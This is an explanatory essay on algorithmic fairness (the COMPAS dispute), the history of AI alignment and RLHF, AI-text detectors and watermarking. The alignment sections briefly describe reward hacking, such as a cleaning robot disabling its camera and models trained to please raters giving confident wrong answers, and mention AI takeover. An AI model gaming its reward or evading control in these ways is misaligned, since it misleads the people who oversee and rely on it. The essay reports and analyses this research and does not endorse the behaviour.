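In May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article that accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

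| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those with a new arrest who had a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
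| Share of those with a higher-risk label who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe defended the software by citing the figures in the last row, which show that the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending.

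ProPublica replied that the company was looking at the score as a judge would. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a given label is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the risk of being mislabeled. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the judge's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

These percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in the same reply. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of the Black defendants it rated higher risk. The correct figure is 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk.

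### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple identity connects the two sides' figures:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the software labels high risk.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
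- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the software labels low risk.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the software correctly flags 350 of them. Those 350 must make up 70% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%.

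In the second group the base rate is 30%. The software correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 13%. In both groups, 70% of the people flagged reoffend, and the software misses 30% of reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

Removing the gap changes something else. The software could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30% by wrongly flagging another 120 people, but then only half of those flagged in that group would reoffend. Or it could lower the first group's rate to 13% and keep the PPV at 0.7, but it would then miss 350 of the 500 people who reoffend.

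In Broward County the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates between the two groups remained at a higher cutoff.

Other researchers independently reached similar conclusions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) concerns average scores instead of labels. It proves that when base rates differ, only perfect prediction can make a score mean the same thing in both groups and also give both groups the same average score among reoffenders and the same average score among non-reoffenders. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) lists researchers at Google, Stanford, Chicago, Harvard and Cornell who studied the question.

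The conflict predates COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers had found incompatible definitions of fairness in educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves that software can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another, as long as the two groups' data differ. Passing every possible test is a demanding standard, because a failed test may pick up a difference that nobody considers unjust. Still, passing a list of tests cannot by itself settle whether the software is fair.

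### Choosing a measure

The identity shows which combinations of measures are impossible, but the choice of which measure to give up depends partly on what happens to people labeled high-risk. Chouldechova notes that federal courts use a different risk score to decide who gets help in avoiding further crime. There, a false positive may give someone help they did not need, while a false negative may deny help to someone who needed it. False positives are much more serious when a high score keeps someone in jail.

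Neither side's measure is a complete account of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure. One problem is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If police arrested more Black people who posed little risk, and COMPAS scored them low, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, even though everyone already labeled higher-risk would keep that label.

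Northpointe's measure has a different weakness because it relies on arrests, which are imperfect evidence of crime. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for Black and white defendants and still overstate how dangerous the Black defendants are.

Even so, putting numbers on fairness was useful. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk assessments, which found that most had been tested in only one or two U.S. studies, often by their own developers. One of the reviewers found no substantial body of research on whether the scores were racially biased. Once researchers had definitions of fairness they could calculate, a newsroom could use public records to check a commercial product, and mathematicians could show that some promises of fairness were impossible to keep.

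A definition can wrongly appear to have settled the argument. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The proof could be correct, but somebody would still have to justify the definition of fairness it used. A county that buys a score without asking for that justification lets the seller choose what counts as fair.

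### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists often treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that this habit, called abstraction, misleads people who work on fairness. What has to be fair is the decision to jail or release someone, and software is only part of how a court makes it. They described five traps:

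- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that produces the result. A developer may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if the court follows the score, but judges often depart from it.
- The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness.
- The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing an employee because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so the law cares about more than the outcome.
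- The *ripple effect trap* is ignoring how a tool changes the people who use it. A judge who sees a number for dangerousness at every sentencing may give less thought to rehabilitation, which has no number.
- The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology.

Selbst and colleagues advise developers to model at least one social element, such as how judges respond to scores. They admit that nobody can include everything, and their advice is little help to a developer deciding where to stop. It is more useful to a buyer, who can ask what a promise of fairness covers.

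Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will drop out, but their contracts usually do not let them inspect or change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test six ways of making such predictions fairer without altering the model. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. Two of the corrections favoured groups already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

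In what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", the measures the college sees improve while some groups of students suffer as many errors as before, or more. They used their own model and simulated the limits of a contract, so other colleges may get different results. But the accountability problem comes from the contracts themselves, because the seller decides what to predict and how, while the college has to answer for whether students are treated fairly.

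### From the control problem to a cleaning robot

The other worry, about AI acting against people's wishes, reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Bostrom asked how people could prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human ability. He called the task of controlling such a system the "control problem".

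*Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that he divided the task of getting an AI to do what its sponsor wants into two principal-agent problems. In a principal-agent problem, one party relies on another to carry out its wishes. The first is between the sponsor of an AI project and the people who build the system, and organisations have long dealt with such problems through contracts, supervision and audits. The second, between the developers and the AI, was new, and alignment researchers concentrated on it. Solving both would get the sponsor what it wanted without giving anyone else a say.

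In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed research that engineers could start immediately. They thought talk of superintelligence often became too speculative, so they wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Their main example was an office cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five ways a cleaning robot can go wrong. If its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera, which the paper calls reward hacking. It may throw away somebody's phone because asking about every object would take too long, which is a problem of oversight. It may push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. Habits it learned in an office may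 also be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy, deliberate misuse and economic policy as related topics, and strongly supported work on them. But their definition of an accident requires that a designer had a task in mind and the system did something else. If a company builds a robot to spy on its staff and the robot does so perfectly, no accident has happened by that definition. This was a sensible way to divide up research, but it meant researchers could solve all five problems without asking whether anyone should have built the system.

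Within a year or so, researchers had made small tests of several of these problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced simple games in which a program moves around a grid to earn points. In some of them, the visible points did not count everything the designers cared about, such as whether the program had pushed a box into a corner where it would be stuck, so the designers kept a second, hidden score that did. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible points but failed the tests in which the two scores differed.

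The designers had expected this, since nothing in the programs dealt with the problem. The tests were useful because researchers could try a new method and see whether it did better, which they could not have done with a goal like "make superintelligence safe". Researchers also began to use the word "safety" more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey included monitoring and the effects of AI on wider systems under that term.

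### A narrow definition of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match a chosen target, but people have never agreed on the target. In April 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. That December, in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition but reported that Christiano's was gaining acceptance.

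Christiano's definition of alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant is trying to get what somebody wants and buys apples when they prefer oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano also separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. He later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "intent alignment" was a more specific name for the first problem.

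In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at about 10%, but said this covered only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't even trying to do so. He acknowledged that the figure left out most of what people normally worry about. Some researchers objected that a narrow definition of alignment makes the problems it excludes, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI, seem less urgent. Others later argued that even successful alignment would not be enough.

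"Alignment" soon had several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that does not make society worse, and AI that does not take over. They show that work on one aim can hinder another. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors makes it more reliable, but someone who fears a takeover may object to making a system more capable before anyone can control it. A company that has improved only reliability can truthfully say that it has improved alignment.

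### Training on human preferences

People often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, and the method that made alignment part of ordinary product development began with that difficulty. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better.

OpenAI used a similar method on language models. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes three steps:

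1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and contractors rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. Engineers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty when it moves too far from the model produced in the first step, because otherwise it may find strange answers that earn high scores without being good.

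The scores in the second step come from a simple formula:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Engineers could now compare two training methods by asking people which model's answers they preferred.

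OpenAI's paper also discussed whose preferences these were. About 40 contractors did the work, following OpenAI's instructions, and they agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody, so when people consistently disagree, it cannot match both sides' preferences. Paying for more comparisons would measure the disagreement more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about it.

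The method also rewards whatever the contractors like. If they prefer a confident wrong answer because they do not notice the mistake, the model learns to give confident wrong answers. This is a version of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described using the example of a cleaning robot.

### Gabriel's two questions

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divided the alignment problem into two questions. The technical one is how to build values or principles into an AI so that it reliably does what it should. The normative one is which values or principles to choose.

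Gabriel showed how much an AI's behaviour depends on its alignment target. An AI could be aligned with a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have with better information, their interests, or moral values. If someone trying to stop smoking asked for cigarettes, an AI that follows instructions would order them, while one that serves the person's interests might not.

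Gabriel thought that the technical work and the choice of values were too closely connected for engineers to finish the technical work before society chose the values. For example, a method that trains an AI to maximise a single score suits moral theories that add up benefits more than it suits theories based on rights. Engineers who choose the method may therefore make some values easier to adopt than others before anybody has debated them.

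He looked for principles that people could accept as fair despite their deep moral disagreements, and did not think that philosophers had to find the one true moral theory first. He suggested several ways to find such principles, including drawing on human rights and voting. This makes the normative question largely one of governance, because people need a procedure that they consider legitimate.

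Researchers have often set governance aside. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) began their review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, with 172 papers, mostly from a field in which researchers started publishing in earnest around 2015. They then excluded 87 under rules that favoured papers on implementation over papers on AI's governance or moral status. They considered those subjects relevant but left them for another analysis. A reader who knew the field only through such a review would learn little about the debate over who should choose the values.

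### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team meant to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead it. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, test it thoroughly, and then run it on large amounts of computing power to work on aligning much more capable systems.

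OpenAI presented this as one part of AI safety. In the announcement, it also called for new institutions to govern superintelligence and said other staff were working on misuse, bias and economic disruption. The technical goal was still unusually ambitious, because nobody knew how to supervise a system much more capable than its supervisors.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on part of that problem, using a weak model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older and made many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 often did much better than its supervisor and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked far less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Defining the problem narrowly made it possible to measure progress and see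 where the method failed.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

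More computing power might not have solved the problem in four years. But how much to give the team was a governance decision, and OpenAI's leaders made it alone. Carmakers that wanted more time in 1972 had to apply to the EPA and defend their requests at public hearings. OpenAI set its own deadline and budget, and no outside body could make it keep to them or explain why it hadn't.

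## Detecting AI-written text after the fact, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike and three colleagues at OpenAI released a free program to detect AI-written text. Teachers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had written their students' essays. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the program caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July because it was not accurate enough.

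Detectors are much better now than they were then, and some well-known objections no longer apply to the best of them. Schools still disagree about what they are entitled to do to a student based on a detector's score.

### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from examples. OpenAI took human-written texts, split each into a prompt and a response, and had various language models answer the same prompts. It then trained another language model to tell the human responses from the machine ones. Such a classifier scores each new text, and its maker sets the threshold score for labeling a text AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text.

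Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, and a detector can apply the same estimates to a finished text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define a text's entropy as

entropy = −(1/N) × sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

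where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns. Perplexity, the more common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the entropy. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Machine text usually has a lower perplexity, because the model that wrote it favoured likely tokens.

Al Ali and colleagues measured the entropy of Czech texts and found an average of 3.30 for human writing from newspapers, magazines and books, and 2.14 for GPT-4o's imitations of it (perplexities of about 27 and 8.5). But academic abstracts are predictable whoever writes them. Thesis abstracts that students wrote before ChatGPT existed averaged 2.34, so a threshold halfway between the first two averages would flag most of them as AI-written. Some newer methods try to correct for this by comparing the probabilities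 that different models assign to the same text.

A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage a student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, a July 2026 paper, points out that AI detectors cannot cite such evidence, so nobody can check their output against a source. They return a label and a probability, and the probability can mislead. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was unlike its training data.

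### Why 9% was too many

Suppose a school runs OpenAI's 2023 classifier on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The program flags 26 of the AI essays and 81, or 9%, of the 900 human ones. About three-quarters of the 107 flagged students are innocent, and the program misses 74 students who used AI.

The result depends heavily on how many students use AI. If AI had written half of the essays, the program would flag 130 correctly and 45 wrongly, and a flag would be right about 74% of the time instead of 24%. This percentage is the positive predictive value from the COMPAS dispute, and a teacher cannot calculate it without knowing how common AI use is in the class. Published figures help only a little. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) reports that 19.4% of American university submissions had an AI score above 80%, but those scores came from Turnitin's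 own detector and include its mistakes.

Even a low error rate affects many people when a university checks everything. Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments at Washington State University in autumn 2024, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors there. The memo attributes a false positive rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, and Davis calculates that the lower rate would produce about 1,485 false flags. That assumes students wrote all the assessments themselves. If AI had written a fifth of them, there would still be about 1,190 false flags.

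### Is there a limit to detection?

Better engineering can lower these error rates, but in 2023 some researchers argued that it would eventually run out of room. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, considered the best detector anyone could possibly build. A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible gap between the probability that an AI text falls in such a set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and AI write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap. It follows that

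share of AI texts caught ≤ share of human texts wrongly flagged + TV

To catch 90% of AI essays while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89. Adding up this limit over every possible false positive rate gives the result for which the paper is known:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.5, the best possible detector reaches 0.875. With a TV of 0.2, it reaches only 0.68.

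The theorem holds for any two sources of text. Sadasivan and colleagues used it to forecast that detection would become harder as models improved, but this forecast also assumes that better models write more like people. They supported that assumption with experiments on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, in which larger models came closer to human text. They could not directly measure the distance between model and human text for full-length texts, because there are far too many possible texts.

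Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector need not judge from a single sample. If somebody collects *n* independent texts from the same source, the distance between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. To reach a chosen AUROC, the best detector needs a number of texts on the order of

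(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text quadruples the number of texts needed to tell them apart. At a TV of 0.1, a detector given one text can reach an AUROC of only about 0.6, but enough posts from one social media account could still show whether a bot runs it. Longer texts help for a similar reason. OpenAI called its classifier very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and Turnitin recommends at least 300 words.

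The reply is correct, but it helps a social media company more than it helps a teacher. The company may have hundreds of posts from one account, while the teacher often has to decide about one essay. Collecting the student's other essays does not solve this, because a student who used AI only once will have written the others without it.

### Non-native writers

The most influential criticism of detectors was that they mistook the work of non-native English writers for AI-written text more often than that of native writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and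 about 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

Liang and colleagues blamed perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences easier to predict. To test this explanation, they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the average share flagged as AI-written rose from 5% to 57%. The result is good evidence for the explanation, though the detectors may also have picked up traces of ChatGPT. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

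Later tests of newer detectors produced different results. Pangram, which sells one, reported no false positives on the same 91 essays in its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). It put the rate for an updated version of GPTZero at 7.7%, or 1.1% if essays labeled "possible AI content" were not counted as flagged. Pangram's detector also wrongly flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities who were learning English. This second result is more informative, because a company can prepare for a well-known public test.

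Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector. Non-native essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech grammar gives learners more opportunities for mistakes. When they measured Liang's English essays with their newer model, the TOEFL essays were still more predictable. The original finding therefore seems to hold for English and for detectors that depend on perplexity, but it does not apply to detectors in general.

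A detector can be unbiased and still be very inaccurate. The simplest one that Al Ali and colleagues built treated essays by native and non-native speakers about equally, but it wrongly flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT's release.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from before 2023, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector, and one designed for GPT-2 flagged 93%. A school that downloads a free detector could therefore end up with one that flags almost everybody's work. Human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it did not measure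 bias directly.

### The best detectors in 2026

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only written instructions, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At Gemini's rates, a school checking 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, would catch 97 of those 100 and falsely accuse a student in fewer than one in ten such batches.

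One member of the team works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, so tests by outsiders matter. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 by recent models, although a detector with a true error rate of 1% could also get 200 texts right by chance. Other commercial products did less well than Pangram in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which gives Pangram an overall score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897, and notes that Originality.ai wrongly flagged more human text.

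By the inequality above, a detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives only if the TV is about 0.97 or more. Models have become much more capable since 2023, but their ordinary prose remained easy to distinguish from human writing in these tests. The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues still holds, but their forecast has so far been wrong for text that nobody has tried to disguise. People can alter AI text to make it harder to detect, and detector makers retrain their programs in response.

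AI-edited text is much harder to detect. Desai and colleagues asked separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, the best general-purpose models recognised the AI prose only about 80% of the time. In the study of scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. The share it missed depended strongly on which language model version had rewritten them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, nevertheless used Pangram to screen submissions to one of its 2026 tracks.

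A school can catch more edited text by acting on weaker signals, but it will then accuse more innocent people. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, and very few received the "AI" label. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

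Part of this difficulty is disagreement about which texts count as AI-written. Some of the polished texts in the benchmarks differed from the originals in only about 2% of their words. Desai and colleagues count these as AI prose, but Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the team did not score Pangram on these texts. More training data cannot settle which definition a school should use, because that depends on what help the school allows.

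Unlike older detectors, general-purpose models can also explain their verdicts and quote the passages that influenced them. Schools should be careful about treating these explanations as evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that a person had written it before AI writing tools existed. When it made this argument about texts that expressed human ideas in AI-written prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%. The same models can often identify human authors too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference, so anyone who uses a chatbot to catch AI text can also use it to expose people who were promised anonymity.

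None of these tests included Turnitin, the detector in the best-documented dispute over a false accusation. Schools cannot assume that Pangram's results apply to it.

### Who answers for a false accusation

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it and sent the university results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written.

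The academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and required him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote in an email to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to "make their own decision", but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal. This is a small-scale case of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, since the professor relied on Turnitin's score and the university relied on the professor, who thought it would decide for itself.

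In January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge decided that a university must have a rational basis for punishing a student and follow its own rules. She found that the professor's email had undermined his own accusation, and that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the officer judge an appeal against his own decision. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but the judge did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin was accurate.

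That leaves the student with much of the work of clearing their name. Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused*, reported that a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F for alleged AI use got it overturned on appeal. A University of Michigan student who sued over similar discipline could not use a pseudonym, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Suing to clear one's name can therefore make the accusation public.

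More accurate detectors will lead to fewer false accusations, but they may make each one harder to fight. A hearing board that knows a detector wrongly flags only one in ten thousand human-written essays will tend to trust its result, and the student still has no source text to compare the essay with. Drafts, editing history and a conversation about the essay can help, provided that somebody is required to consider them.

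The companies bear little of this burden. Newby sued Adelphi, not Turnitin. OpenAI said its classifier should not be "a primary decision-making tool", and Turnitin gives schools similar advice. Yet Turnitin keeps rights over the essays. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* quotes its licence for papers from outside the European Union, which is "perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable" and covers providing and improving its services. Nissenbaum called this combination ownership without liability.

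### What universities have changed

Washington State cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis's memo reports that a third of the university's hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. These findings meant that the university could not justify punishing the students, not that all of them were innocent. Students could not see the detector's report, so they could not raise a problem before their instructor did. The university had already refused to accept a detector result as the only evidence, and it kept that policy. Davis lists six other research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned Turnitin's detector in academic integrity cases.

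Several universities left Turnitin for other reasons. In 2026 the company planned new terms on processing students' work with AI tools. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania had decided after a pilot to keep the detector as "a starting point, not a final verdict", but then let the contract lapse on legal advice because the new terms would allow Turnitin to use student papers to develop AI products (Arcadia University, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, 2026). Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Southampton and Newcastle gave similar reasons for leaving. Turnitin told her that it trains a classifier to recognise AI text, not a generative model. It postponed the new terms after protests from British universities, and Piatt (2026) says in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* that the company will not introduce them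 during the 2026–27 academic year.

The University of Westminster will stop using Turnitin in July 2027. It objected to the detectors as "probabilistic rather than conclusive", but it also wanted to stop running two systems for submitting coursework. These departures are poor evidence that detection does not work, because they reflect concerns about data rights, cost and convenience as well as accuracy.

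A university that stops using a detector still doesn't know whether its students can write. Davis asks instructors to redesign assessments across whole degrees, instead of one course at a time, so that some parts are secure against AI. He recommends the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates secure assessments from open ones. In a secure assessment, such as a supervised exam, staff can see who is doing the work. In an open one, they assume that students may use AI and design the task accordingly.

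Supervised exams do not suit everything a university wants to teach. A long research essay, for example, is hard to write in an exam hall, so the university has to say which skills a student must demonstrate alone.

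## Watermarking: from voluntary pledge to legal duty, 2023 to 2026

A detector has to work from an essay's wording alone. The company that runs an AI model could make detection easier by watermarking the text as the model writes it, which adds a hidden statistical signal that a matching tool can recognise later. Researchers had workable text watermarks by early 2023, but no law made companies use them until August 2026, when European law began requiring companies that supply AI systems to mark their output. European lawmakers said much less about who may look for the mark and what anyone has to do after finding one.

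### The pledges of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises at the White House. One was to develop ways for people to know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". The detailed version was narrower than the announcement, covering sound and pictures but not text, and it set no deadline or penalty. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same subjects came into force.

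OpenAI was already working on a watermark for text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with the company, had proposed a method in 2022. In August 2024 Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that a tool had been ready for about a year but OpenAI had not released it. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% accurate when ChatGPT had written enough new text. But in an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. OpenAI also said that determined users could get around the watermark, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language.

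The second-language objection deserves an answer, but the survey points to a problem that better engineering could not solve. The first company to mark its text risks losing customers to companies that don't. Carmakers had a similar reason to leave catalytic converters off their cars in the 1960s, even though California had certified the devices as practical. A rule that applies to every company removes much of this disadvantage.

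### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the method that is easiest to follow. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then picks the next token at random, favouring those with high scores. The watermark changes the scores slightly:

1. Before each choice, a program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
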